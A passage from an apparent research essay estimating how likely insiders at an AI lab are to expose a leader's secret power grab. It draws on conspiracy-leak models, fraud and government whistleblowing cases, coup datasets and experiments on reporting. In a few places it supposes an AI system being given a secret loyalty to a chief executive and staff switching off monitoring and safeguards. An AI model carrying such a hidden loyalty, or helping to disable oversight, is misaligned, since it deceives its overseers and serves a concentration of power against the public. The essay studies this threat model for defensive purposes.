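If h is 2% per person per year, a fraud that 50 people know about for five years is almost certain to come out, but a scheme that ten people know about for six months has only a 10% chance of coming out. The ten-person scheme would have an even chance of exposure if h were about 14% (ln 2 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.139), seven times as high. At 2%, the same six-month scheme would almost certainly come out if a thousand people knew, so the chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people a lab leader would have to tell. The AI Futures scenario takes about two months, and at 2% about 210 people would have to know throughout for an even chance of exposure.

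The fraud statistics suggest that 2% may be too high a value for h. If employees expose 4% of large frauds, the formula gives hNT ≈ 0.04. With h at 2%, that is only two person-years of knowledge per fraud. The median detected fraud in the 2009 study lasted 1.2 years, so fewer than two people would have known about a typical one. But Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. If ten people knew, h would be about 0.3%. That is close to the rough estimate for Volkswagen in the previous section, though both depend on a guess about how many people knew.

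The frauds in these statistics are often much less shocking than a coup, which is a reason to expect a higher rate for a power grab. In one case, the drugstore chain CVS allegedly failed to tell investors that a shortage of pharmacists was holding back its expansion, and few employees would risk a career to expose that. Other employees may have stopped a fraud by complaining internally, and those cases would be missing from the data. An h well above 0.3% is plausible for a plot to seize a government, but we can't use the fraud data to estimate how far above.

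### Grimes's model and its critics

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same kind of curve to argue that large conspiracies tend to fail. He hoped the argument would help counter anti-science beliefs, since a hoax that needed thousands of participants should have leaked long ago. The idea is reasonable, but the original mathematics contained a mistake that matters when applying it to an AI lab.

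Grimes allowed the number of conspirators to change over time but kept a formula that is valid only when the overall rate of leaks is constant. Suppose ten people know a secret for five years, and the leak rate h is 2% per person per year. The chance that the secret has come out is 1 − exp(−0.02 × 10 × 5), or 63%. If five of them then die, the formula gives 1 − exp(−0.02 × 5 × 6), or 45%, after six years. But the chance that the secret has already come out can't fall. The right method is to add up the risk year by year. The first five years contribute 50 person-years and the sixth contributes five, so the probability is 67%. Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk in this way.

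The repaired version works for a lab where the number of informed people grows or shrinks. If AI systems took over work that 40 people had been doing, the scheme would stop adding new witnesses, but those 40 would still know what they had learned, so they should stay in the count, unlike the conspirators who died. Those who left the company might find it easier to talk.

The journalist Martin Robbins called the research flawed in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017). In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), he argued that without the faulty equations only a standard probability curve remained, and that the values Grimes had put into it were unsupportable. In the same discussion, Richard Tol pointed out that the statistician David Cox had published survival models with changing probabilities in 1972. Robbins's complaint about inputs also applies to the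 simple exposure model, which uses standard mathematics but whose result depends almost entirely on h, a value nobody has measured.

*Do conspiracies tend to fail?*, a philosophical paper that calls Grimes's study seriously flawed, argues that there is little reason to think conspiracies usually fail, because nobody knows how many succeed. The Andersen study is valuable because its method avoids this selection problem, at least for accounting fraud, but nobody has an equivalent for political conspiracies.

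### Why insiders do not act independently

The formula treats each insider as an independent chance of exposure, but people in the same company share a boss, a culture and fears. At Volkswagen, whatever kept one engineer from calling the regulator probably kept his colleagues from calling too. Suppose that nobody would ever speak in half of all companies, and that h is 4% in the other half. The average is still 2%, but the chance of exposure for 50 people over five years falls from 99% to 50%, because adding witnesses makes no difference in half the companies. For ten people over six months, the chance barely changes, from about 10% to 9%. So the model is least reliable when there are many insiders, which is also when it gives the highest chance of exposure.

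Leaders also choose whom to tell, and a chief executive would start with the most loyal people. Those with doubts may leave before they learn much, as several Theranos scientists did before the launch. The people who learn of a scheme are therefore not a random sample of the staff.

Insiders can also encourage one another. An accusation is more credible when several people tell the same story, as at Theranos, but that doesn't produce a first disclosure if everyone is waiting for somebody else to go first. It would help more if colleagues told each other early what they had seen, but separate teams and confidentiality rules make this harder.

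### Why the rate changes over time

The chance that someone will speak also changes over time. It is zero until they understand what they are seeing. At Theranos it rose when the company began testing patients, and at Volkswagen it seems to have jumped when regulators threatened to withhold approval for the new models. It may fall as people become implicated, because an engineer who has written part of the code or approved a false report has more to lose by revealing the fraud than when he first heard of it.

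Delay matters most for a fast scheme. Suppose insiders first try to fix things internally, and nobody goes outside the company until they have known for a year. If h is 2% after that, 50 people who know for five years still have a 98% chance of exposing the scheme, because they lose only one of the five years. If the scheme lasts six months, even a thousand people would not expose it. A year is an extreme case, but even a three-month delay would take up half the time available in a six-month scheme and all of it in the AI Futures scenario.

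## Secret programmes, abuses of office and coup plots exposed from inside government

A dishonest chief executive can threaten his staff with lawsuits, but a government can also classify the evidence and give orders to the police. Cases in which officials exposed their own government may therefore be a better guide to a power grab than corporate fraud cases. They fall into three groups: secret programmes, an abuse of office, and attempts to seize or keep power by force.

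### Secret programmes

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, commissioned a classified history of American policy in Vietnam, which ran to about 7,000 pages and became known as the Pentagon Papers. It showed that President Johnson's officials were planning to widen the war in 1964 while he campaigned against doing so. Daniel Ellsberg, one of the study's 36 authors, had started work at the Pentagon in August 1964 and knew some of this at the time. He began copying the study in October 1969 and offered it to members of Congress, but they didn't publish it. The *New York Times* published it in June 1971. Prosecutors brought charges that carried up to 115 years in prison, but a judge threw the case out in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. In later life Ellsberg urged other officials not to wait as long as he had.

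In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept Americans' international calls and emails without the warrants that a 1978 law required. Hundreds of officials, at least, knew about the programme. In March 2004 the leaders of the Justice Department concluded that part of it was unlawful and prepared to resign. Bush changed that part, so they stayed and kept the secret. That spring Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who had worked out that something irregular was going on, rang the *Times* from a payphone. Nearly a dozen current and former officials eventually talked to its reporters, but the paper held the story for more than a year at the White House's request and published it in December 2005. FBI agents searched Tamm's home in 2007, and the Justice Department dropped the case against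 him in 2011. By then Congress had made much of the surveillance legal.

If 1,000 people knew about the wiretapping for an average of two years, a dozen sources works out to a disclosure rate of about 0.6% per person per year. That is in the same range as the estimates for the Volkswagen fraud. But the 1,000 is a guess, and some of the dozen may have talked only because a reporter already had the story.

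Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, began contacting journalists in December 2012, and the first articles appeared in June 2013. The NSA had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk since October 2001, with a secret court's approval from 2006. Ron Wyden, a senator on the intelligence committee, knew about the programme and objected to it, but he couldn't lawfully describe it. In 2011 he told the Senate only that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government was interpreting the law. Hardly anyone outside government understood what he meant. The Justice Department charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia ever since. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, but other programmes he revealed continued.

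Both surveillance programmes had a national security justification and approval from government lawyers. A lab leader could offer something similar, such as the need to stay ahead of China and an opinion from the company's counsel. The insiders who objected mostly argued about the law with their superiors, and the public learned of one programme after four years and the other after more than eleven.

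### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

In a phone call on 25 July 2019, President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden, Trump's political rival. Trump was withholding military aid to Ukraine at the time. About a dozen officials listened to the call. Eighteen days later, on 12 August, an intelligence officer who had not been on the call but had heard about it from colleagues filed a complaint with the inspector general of the intelligence agencies, an internal watchdog.

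At the rates suggested by the fraud cases, a report this quick should almost never happen. Twelve people knowing for 18 days adds up to about 0.6 person-years. If each had a 0.3% chance per year of reporting, the chance of any report in that time would be about one in 560, or about one in 85 if each had a 2% chance. Choosing a famous case because somebody reported it makes the rate look high. But Alexander Vindman, an army officer on the White House staff who had listened to the call, also took his concerns to the White House's lawyers almost immediately. Two separate objections in under three weeks suggest that the exposure rate can be far higher than it was at Volkswagen.

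The conduct was not plainly criminal. The Justice Department considered whether Trump had broken campaign-finance law and decided that he hadn't. Congress's auditors later found that withholding the aid had broken a budget law, but that law has no criminal penalty. The officer had a procedure for reporting abuses, including ones that weren't crimes, and an official whose job was to receive the reports.

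Even so, the complaint almost didn't reach Congress. The inspector general judged it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, didn't pass it on. On 9 September the inspector general told Congress that a complaint existed. The administration released the aid two days later, and the *Washington Post* reported the complaint's subject on 18 September. The House impeached Trump and the Senate acquitted him. The complainant stayed officially anonymous, though Trump's supporters circulated a name and threats followed. Trump removed Vindman from the White House in February 2020 and dismissed the inspector general in April.

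### Turkey in 2016

On the afternoon of 15 July 2016, a Turkish army major went to the headquarters of the national intelligence agency in Ankara and reported that he had orders to take part in a raid to abduct the agency's chief. According to the official account, the army command then restricted military flights and troop movements, and the plotters, realising that somebody had talked, started that evening instead of at 3 a.m. The coup therefore began while most people were awake. President Erdoğan called on the public to resist, crowds confronted the soldiers, and the attempt collapsed by morning. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters.

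Turkish prosecutors describe planning meetings in a villa in Ankara in the second week of July, so it was probably at least a week before the plot was exposed. The military later estimated that more than 8,000 of its personnel took part, but many of them were conscripts who thought they were on an exercise. Most of the people involved probably learned of the plot only when the coup attempt began.

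Parts of the official account are in dispute. The agency had been warned hours earlier, yet Erdoğan said he first heard of the coup from his brother-in-law, and the main opposition leader suggested that the government had known in advance and let it happen. The government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees afterwards, which gave it a motive to shape the story, so this case is weaker evidence than the American ones.

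### South Korea in 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law himself, on live television, late on 3 December 2024. Soldiers and police blocked the National Assembly, but lawmakers got in. News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law* reports that 190 of the 300 members voted within three hours to overturn the order, and that Yoon withdrew it about six hours after the announcement. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. He maintains that he meant only to warn the opposition, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

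Accounts differ on how long the plan stayed secret. A special counsel (an independent prosecutor) dated the preparations to before October 2023. According to The Korea Herald's *Military unit prepared for Yoon's martial law plan*, the court rejected that claim and found only that Yoon had told others of his decision by about 1 December. A former senior intelligence official also testified to the special counsel that he had heard of such a plan in July or August 2022, which would mean he knew more than two years before the declaration.

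In August 2024 Kim Min-seok, an opposition politician, publicly warned that the government was preparing for martial law. The president's office dismissed this as propaganda, and many people found it far-fetched, partly because he produced no documents or witnesses.

Shortly before the broadcast, Yoon called 11 members of his cabinet to his office. Several have since testified that he was informing them rather than asking for their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). None of them alerted the public first, though they had very little time.

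The insiders who did speak came forward after the vote. According to Herald Business' *Special prosecutor moves to indict ex-NIS deputy chief Hong Jang-won*, Yoon called Hong, the deputy head of the intelligence service, at about 10:53 p.m. and ordered him to help round people up. Hong made the order public three days later. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, disclosed that Yoon had told him to break down the Assembly's doors and drag out the people inside. Martial law was already over by then, but these accounts helped remove Yoon from office. The Japanese-language report *特別検察官、被告人・尹錫悦の内乱罪認定に決定的な役割果たした証人・洪壮源を立件* (キム and チョン, 2026) describes Hong's testimony as decisive in both the impeachment and the life sentence.

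Both men later became defendants. Kwak got nine years in September 2026, the shortest of five sentences listed in The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The court found that he had played a leading part in the attempt to stop the vote, but reduced his sentence because he had submitted a written statement early and testified consistently. Prosecutors had asked for 20 years, according to 최 (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*. The military had also been more lenient with him, removing him from his post but dismissing two other generals outright, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Defense intel chief dismissed from military over martial law declaration* (2026).

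Hong's case is more troubling. The first special counsel treated him as a witness, but a second indicted him in August 2026, alleging that he had ordered staff to set up contacts with the military's counterintelligence command and sent people to the police, according to OhmyNews' *'정치인 체포 지시' 폭로했는데... 홍장원, 조태용과 함께 재판행*. His lawyers say the prosecutors have taken material out of context. 정 (2026) reports in *'체포 지시 폭로' 홍장원·'서강대교 회군' 조성현…내란 혐의로 재판행* that the same special counsel also charged Cho Sung-hyun, an officer known for turning troops back at a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Both men are charged over their actions that night rather than what they said about it. But someone else who has carried out part of a leader's plan might see these charges and decide to keep quiet.

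### Brazil in 2022

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022. In December he and his defence minister showed the heads of the armed forces drafts of a decree that would have let him overturn the result. The navy commander offered his support, but the army and air force commanders refused. Investigators later found that some officers had also planned to kill the president-elect, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and a Supreme Court judge.

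The two commanders who refused did not go to the police or the press. In January 2023, after Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings, police searched the home of his former justice minister and found a draft decree. Bolsonaro's aide Mauro Cid made a plea bargain that September, four months after his arrest in a separate inquiry. The commanders described the meetings when police questioned them in early 2024, and the court released their testimony in March, 15 months after the events. In September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years and Cid to two.

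The plot failed because the commanders whose troops it needed refused to take part. If they had wavered, there would have been no public disclosure to stop it.

### The cases compared

For Turkey and South Korea, the table counts the lag from the planning that prosecutors or the court described, though the South Korean dates are disputed. For Brazil, it counts from the December 2022 meetings with the commanders. Brazil's prosecutors and Supreme Court dated the wider plot from mid-2021, and counting from then would add about a year and a half to the lag.

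| Case | Who knew | Exposure lag | Channel | Cost to the discloser | Did the conduct stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers | 36 authors of the study, plus senior officials | About 7 years from the 1964 planning | Congress, then the press | Prosecution, later dismissed | Not directly; US troops fought until 1973 |
| Warrantless wiretapping | Hundreds at least | 4 years 2 months | Press | Tamm: search of his home, years under investigation | Partly; Congress legalised much of it |
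| Snowden | No public count; probably hundreds or more | 11 years 8 months for phone records | Press | Espionage charges, exile | Bulk phone records ended in 2015; other programmes continued |
| Ukraine call | About a dozen on the call, and others they told | 18 days to the complaint; 8 weeks to the public | Inspector general, then Congress and press | Threats; dismissal for two officials who helped or objected | Yes, the aid went out |
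| Turkey | Unknown before the day; over 8,000 took part | At least a week | Intelligence agency | Little reliable information | Yes, after a night of fighting |
| South Korea | Roughly ten alleged planners; 11 ministers just before | 2 days (court) or over a year (special counsel), ended by Yoon's own broadcast | Lawmakers and press, about three days after | Kwak: nine years. Hong: facing trial | Yes, before the insiders spoke |
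| Brazil | 34 people charged, plus the two commanders | From the December 2022 meetings: about a month to the draft decree, 15 months to the commanders' account | Police search, then police interviews | Online abuse of the commanders; two years for Cid | Yes, because commanders refused |

The secret programmes took nearly as long to come out as the Theranos fraud did after Holmes's doctored reports, or longer, even though far more people knew about some of them. The Ukraine call took eight weeks to come out. On the shortest datings, the plots in Turkey and South Korea took only days, but the special counsel's dating gives more than a year for South Korea, and the Brazilian commanders' account took 15 months. Where a coup did surface quickly, the main reason was that a coup has to become public to succeed, whereas a surveillance programme can run indefinitely without outsiders noticing. A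 short lag for a coup is therefore only weak evidence that insiders talk quickly.

### Data on plots that never began

A few well-known cases can't show how often coup plots fail because somebody gives them away. The largest list of coups, the *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, records 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) defines a conspiracy as a planned coup that was thwarted before the plotters acted. On these figures, about 24% of known plots were stopped at that stage.

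The list could include a plot by a lab's leaders, because the Cline Center doesn't require plotters to hold public office and its "dissident coup" category can include plots by business owners. The list also counts auto-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally takes over the powers of other branches of government, as Yoon tried to do. Marshall and Marshall's coup list for the Center for Systemic Peace, another widely used source, keeps auto-coups separate from its count of coups.

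However, the 24% isn't reliable, because foiled plots leave much less evidence than coups do. The Cline Center's 2022 version listed 188 conspiracies and 441 successful coups. By 2026 the number of conspiracies listed had risen by 49%, to 281, while the number of successful coups had risen by 7%. Few of these additions can have been new events. Most of the 161 cases of all kinds added in the last two large updates came from rechecking other researchers' lists, according to the Cline Center's record of changes, and 66 of those were events that another team had considered and discarded. The Center also requires two sources for each event, and there may not be even one if a security service quietly transfers a disloyal colonel to a remote post.

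Some recorded plots may also never have existed. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015*, are confident that they have found every successful coup, but they call their coverage of plots "more questionable". They count plots that government officials reported, and separately categorise claims backed by less formal legal proceedings. They note that authorities often use such claims to justify repressing the opposition.

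These errors could make the figure much too high or too low. If half of the Cline Center's 281 conspiracies were invented, others would have foiled about 14% of real plots in advance. If all 281 were real and another 281 such plots went unrecorded, the share would be 39%.

Neither dataset records how a government found out about a plot, so those exposed by an informer, a tapped phone or a careless plotter all count the same. The Cline Center has reclassified a December 2022 case in Brazil from an attempt to a conspiracy, which suggests that the label reveals little about how a plot was exposed. Officers who refuse to join can stop a plot without telling anyone. Governments that fear their armies pay people to listen for plots, so they are likely to catch some that no insider would have reported, but they don't watch technology companies in the same way.

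The data give some reason to doubt that plots usually fail early. Even if 39% of known plots never reached an attempt, most did. But the figures can't show how often individual insiders expose plots, because they don't include how many people knew, for how long, or whether any of them talked.

### Whether government cases are the better reference class

Government cases are closer to a power grab than corporate fraud is in three ways. Secrecy is stricter, since insiders work in compartments and may know only a fragment of what is happening. The accused can claim to be protecting the country. He may also control the people who would investigate him, as the Justice Department's handling of the Ukraine complaint illustrates. These differences suggest that a power grab will be harder to expose than the fraud at Theranos, where inspectors could simply turn up.

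Officials and soldiers also swear an oath to a constitution, which lab employees don't. It is hard to tell how much difference this makes. Vindman cited his oath to explain why he objected, and theirs may have strengthened the Brazilian commanders' resolve. But the officials who ran the wiretapping and the South Korean generals who sent in troops had sworn oaths too. An oath may do more to make people refuse an order than to make them tell outsiders about it, and it gives little guidance when the government's lawyers have declared something legal.

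Officials and lab staff differ more clearly in their legal position. A soldier has a duty to refuse a plainly illegal order and can go to prison for obeying it. In the South Korean case, the court held that even people who learned of the plan only on the day could be accomplices if they recognised its purpose while taking part, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026). Two police chiefs received 12 and 10 years on that basis. An engineer who switches off monitoring at a lab on the chief executive's instructions would usually have no such duty and no such fear of prison. American officials can also take secrets to inspectors general and congressional committees with the clearance to hear them. Lab staff have a manager, perhaps a hotline, and any regulator or journalist they can persuade to listen. The record of officials therefore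 probably overstates how readily lab staff would object.

Ellsberg and Snowden faced long prison sentences for disclosing secrets, while lab staff who talk to a reporter mostly risk their jobs, their shares and a lawsuit. If fear of prison kept the surveillance programmes secret for years, lab employees should talk sooner than NSA staff did. This advantage could disappear if a government merged the leading labs into a classified national project, as happens in the AI Futures scenario. Lab employees would then be under the same secrecy laws as Snowden, which gives company leaders a strong reason to want such a merger.

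It isn't clear which of these effects is larger. The Ukraine complainant reported within weeks through a lawful channel, which left him little risk of prison. Snowden faced prison and distrusted the official channels, and the programme he exposed had run for over a decade. Lab staff are in between, with less to fear than Snowden and fewer places to report than the Ukraine complainant. A reasonable guess is that they would report a power grab faster than officials reported secret surveillance, but more slowly than the Ukraine complainant reported a single shocking phone call.

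Government cases have the same selection problem as the fraud cases, because nobody can list the programmes that stayed secret. They are therefore best used as a check on the fraud figures. The wiretapping and Volkswagen cases suggest similarly low rates of insiders speaking out, although the stakes were very different. This weakens the hope that people will talk just because the matter is more serious.

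### How exposure happened within days

The Ukraine whistleblower, the Turkish major and the South Korean officers show that insiders can act fast enough to matter in a scheme that lasts two months. Each was reacting to a particular order or conversation, and none of them needed months to work out whether it was wrong. The major had been told to help kidnap a man, and the president had phoned Hong and told him to round people up.

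Insiders made no comparable disclosures during the planning stage. South Korean commanders wrote memos about whom to arrest and how to seal off the Assembly, and no insider took the memos to a newspaper. In Turkey, the first known warning came on the day of the coup. A secret loyalty would be planted in an AI system during the equivalent stage, so the system might already be obedient by the time anyone gave an order recognisable as part of a coup.

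The time before the first report is also only part of the delay. The Ukraine complaint took 18 days to write, but 55 days passed between the call and the first press report of what the complaint was about. The AI Futures scenario is over in roughly that time. Disclosure took that long even though the complainant had a legal procedure, a conscientious inspector general and an opposition-controlled House eager to investigate. In Turkey, the warning produced a response within hours because the major told the agency whose chief was the target.

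In Brazil, the two commanders had seen the decree, which was better evidence than almost any lab employee could expect to have. They also held the highest ranks in their services and commanded troops who could protect them. They still kept the matter inside the armed forces until the police asked about it. Their refusal was enough to stop the plan because Bolsonaro couldn't carry it out without soldiers. A lab leader who could use AI systems to carry out a plan would have much less to fear from a refusal like theirs.

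## Experiments and surveys on what moves people to report

The contrast between Theranos and Volkswagen fits the idea that people speak up for victims they can picture, but the two companies differed in many other ways. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time. Psychologists and economists have run experiments that bear on two of the differences between fraud and a power grab. A power grab would harm a whole population, mostly in the future, and its leaders could present it as part of the lab's mission.

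### Giving to one victim or to many

The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to help a known individual more readily than an anonymous or statistical group. The standard example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. Strangers sent her family more than $700,000, which could have saved far more children if spent on preventive health care.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested whether singling somebody out affects giving even without a name or a face. They gave 76 students $10 each, then made half of them lose it by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could share some with a student who had lost it, whose number they drew. The only difference between the groups was whether they drew the number before or after deciding how much to give. In a second experiment, the researchers paid 234 people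 in Pittsburgh $5 for a survey and asked them to give some of it towards a house for a poor family. The letter said either that the charity had already chosen one of four families or that it would choose one later, and nobody learned which family it was.

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) used a much stronger contrast. Some participants saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger, while others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. In one experiment, half the participants first read a short lesson saying that people react more to individuals than to statistics. In another, some read Rokia's story together with the figures.

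| Experiment | Participants | Average gift to the single or already chosen victim | Average gift to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, students (out of $10) | 76 | $3.42 | $2.12 |
| Small and Loewenstein, house for a family (out of $5) | 234 | $2.93 | $2.33 |
| Small and colleagues, no lesson (out of $5) | 121, including the row below | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Small and colleagues, after the lesson (out of $5) | | $1.36 | $1.26 |
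| Small and colleagues, with and without figures (out of $5) | 159 | $2.38; $1.43 with the figures added | $1.14 |

The lesson halved gifts to Rokia and barely changed gifts to the millions. Small and colleagues got a similar result when people did arithmetic before deciding, rather than answering questions about their feelings. If this is right, it matters for whistleblowing, because insiders think for a long time before they speak. Adam Rosendorff, the Theranos laboratory director, spent months considering how to reveal what he knew. Such reflection might weaken an insider's sympathy for a particular patient, and it wouldn't create sympathy for a population.

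### What happened when others looked again

The average effect across studies is much smaller than in the first Rokia experiment. In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.10. Gifts in the Rokia experiment typically varied by about $2 around their average, so a correlation of 0.05 would mean a difference of roughly 20 cents out of $5, compared with the original $1.66. The correlation was 0.10 when researchers identified a single victim and −0.09 when they identified a group.

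In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed the same pool and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The correlation fell to 0.002, or less than one cent. They then repeated two of the Rokia experiments online with about 1,000 people, and identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in gifts (ηp² = 0.000). FORRT's replication database lists this as the only attempt to replicate *Sympathy and callousness*, and as a failure. In another replication, Feldman and a different group of co-authors asked 1,835 Americans about either one sick child or a group of eight, and naming and picturing the children made no difference. Feldman lists more null results in a signed peer review, including three studies by other researchers with 1,508 participants in all.

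The case against the effect isn't conclusive. Maier and colleagues asked people what they would give, whereas Small and colleagues collected real dollar bills. Lee and Feeley left the 2003 experiments out of their pooled analysis because they didn't count the recipients as victims. The finding that people give more once somebody has been singled out therefore still stands, but it depends on two modest samples with p-values of 0.02 and 0.05.

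If the effect is close to zero, the lack of an identifiable victim like Rokia is a much weaker reason to expect insiders to keep quiet about a power grab. But the same research also weakens the hope that the size of the harm would move people. Maier and colleagues think their participants were insensitive to how many people needed help. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that larger groups of victims drew less help. Neither result suggests that an engineer who would speak up for a hundred patients would be much more willing to do so for a hundred million citizens.

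The explanations that researchers have offered for the effect are somewhat more encouraging. People seem to care about the share of a group that suffers. A disease that kills 100 people out of 100 seems a calamity, while one that kills 100 people across a whole country is much less disturbing. A power grab would harm nearly everyone in the country, so the share would be very high. Its victims are also already determined, in the sense that Small and Loewenstein tested, because nobody has to draw a number to find out who they are. But the harm itself may not happen, and the 2003 experiments didn't vary whether it would.

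Small and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which participants felt angrier at an identifiable culprit and punished that person more. An insider at a lab would know the culprit by name and might have worked with him for years. That could provoke the anger that a faceless population doesn't, although people often find it hard to accuse somebody they know and like.

All of these researchers measured donations. Their participants gave up at most $10, in private and within minutes, and nobody could punish them for it. An insider who reports a leader risks their own career and may ruin someone else's. Even a solid result about donations would be weak evidence about the decision to report.

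### Whether other people can see the harm

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could report a simulated fraud that benefited a firm at the public's expense. In some versions, members of the public could express approval or disapproval of the whistleblower. The prospect of being judged made participants more likely to report when the public knew about the damage the fraud did, and less likely when it didn't.

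Willingness to report depended on whether an audience would understand why somebody had spoken, as well as on whether the insider could see the harm. An engineer at Volkswagen could have explained "we cheat on pollution tests" to a neighbour in one sentence. An engineer who had to explain that a training run might have made a model secretly favour the chief executive would sound much odder, and might expect the reaction that Kim Min-seok got when he warned South Koreans about martial law. Butler and colleagues recommend shielding whistleblowers from publicity when the public can't easily see the harm. They also found that only left-leaning participants responded to the prospect of approval or disapproval, so the effect may not be general.

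Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, ran his experiment in a real workplace, the Afghan Ministry of Education. He asked employees to report confidentially on whether their colleagues turned up for work. The main victims of absence were pupils, who were a diffuse group too. Among employees who heard about the penalties that absentees might face, 15% reported somebody. Among those who had a guarantee that the government would never see the reports, only 6% did. (Paying for reports backfired when the penalties were real, apparently because people disliked profiting from a colleague's punishment.)

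Employees were more than twice as likely to report when it could make a difference. That counts against the view that people ignore harm to strangers. It also suggests that insiders' decisions to report a power grab depend partly on whether they expect somebody with power to act. An insider who thinks that no regulator could stop the chief executive has less reason to contact one. Fiorin also asked employees directly, and even then 85% in Kabul reported nobody. Most people at a lab will never have an outsider ask them whether they have seen anything that worries them.

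### Fairness against loyalty

A leader attempting a power grab would appeal to loyalty. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2014) distinguish norms that bind people to their own group, such as loyalty, from norms that apply to everybody, such as fairness. Reporting a colleague may be fair to outsiders but disloyal to the group.

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, found in all five of their studies that the balance between these values predicted who reports. People who valued fairness more, relative to loyalty, said they would be more willing to report unethical behaviour. In two experiments that encouraged participants to endorse one value or the other, those nudged towards fairness became more willing to report. When people described occasions from their own lives, those who had reported something tended to explain it by fairness, and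 those who had kept quiet by loyalty. In the final study, a similar nudge towards fairness led to more actual whistleblowing in an online marketplace.

The final study is the most useful because it compares how many people report misconduct with how many say they would. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), by the psychologists Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, a researcher asked students to recommend a sensory deprivation experiment to their fellow students, even though he told them it had badly frightened earlier participants. The students could instead report him to an ethics committee. Of 149 students, 77% wrote the recommendation and 9% reported him. Another 138 students were only told about the situation and asked what they would do, and 65% said they would report him while 4% said they would go along with it. A survey in which most lab employees said they would expose a power grab would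 be about as unreliable.

Dungan, Young and Waytz then studied real workplaces in *The Power of Moral Concerns in Predicting Whistleblowing Decisions* (2019). They used a 2010 survey of about 42,000 US federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects the civil service from political interference. Moral concerns helped predict who had reported wrongdoing, even after controlling for features of the workplace and the situation. Earlier reviews had found no consistent link between personal values and whistleblowing, perhaps because conscientious people often have moral reasons both to report and to stay quiet. The survey can't show that the concerns came first, though, because people who risked their jobs by reporting may later remember having done it on principle.

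The Board's own 2011 analysis of the survey is at least as relevant. Employees rated the chance to save lives, and whether their agency would do anything about the problem, as more important than punishment or reward. These answers may be biased, since they make the respondents look good. They are still worrying for an AI lab, because planting a secret loyalty causes no immediate deaths, and an employee might reasonably doubt that anyone would act on a report.

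### A mission as an excuse and as a standard

In the experiments on fairness and loyalty, the two values conflict. A lab leader who says he is taking control to save humanity can appeal to both, by asking for loyalty to the team and saying that the team is protecting everyone else from a reckless competitor or from a government that would misuse the technology. An employee who believes him sees no conflict, so the balance between the two values that Waytz and colleagues measured may not predict much about whether that employee reports.

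Employees can also use a company's mission against the leaders who invoke it. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that the company's primary duty is to humanity, and commits it to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". An employee who saw the chief executive secretly arranging to control a government could quote that commitment to colleagues and to a journalist. It is harder to evade than labs' general promise to benefit humanity, because almost any seizure of power can be defended as good for humanity in the long run. A leader bound by the charter's wording would have to argue that the concentration of power was not undue.

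Evidence on whether loyalty corrupts people is mixed. Hildreth and colleagues (2016) ran nine studies, some with members of student fraternities. People who were more loyal to their group generally cheated less, apparently because pledging loyalty made them think about ethics. When the researchers made competition intense, the loyal members cheated more. AI labs compete fiercely with one another, and their leaders often describe the competition as a race with China, so staff who love the mission may be more like the loyal members under intense competition. However, cheating in a study is a small offence, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone reported it.

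van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often choose between two loyalties, one to a narrow group such as their team and one to a wider group such as the public. In their research, the decision depended on how abstractly people thought about the situation, and they suggest that reminding employees of the wider groups they belong to could make reporting easier. Here abstract thinking might help, although it seemed to harden donors in the Rokia experiments. In an article for the *New York Times*, Waytz, Dungan and Young make a similar suggestion, which is to describe whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" and to stress fairness in mission statements. They also concede that a five-minute writing task won't make government contractors leak secrets.

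How colleagues treat a dissenter also matters. A review by Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describes studies in which people who had done something morally questionable denigrated those who spoke out against it. In a power grab, the number of such people would grow as employees granted permissions and switched off safeguards. An employee who objected in the first week would face colleagues who hadn't yet done anything to be ashamed of, but a month later many of them might need to believe that the objector was betraying the mission.

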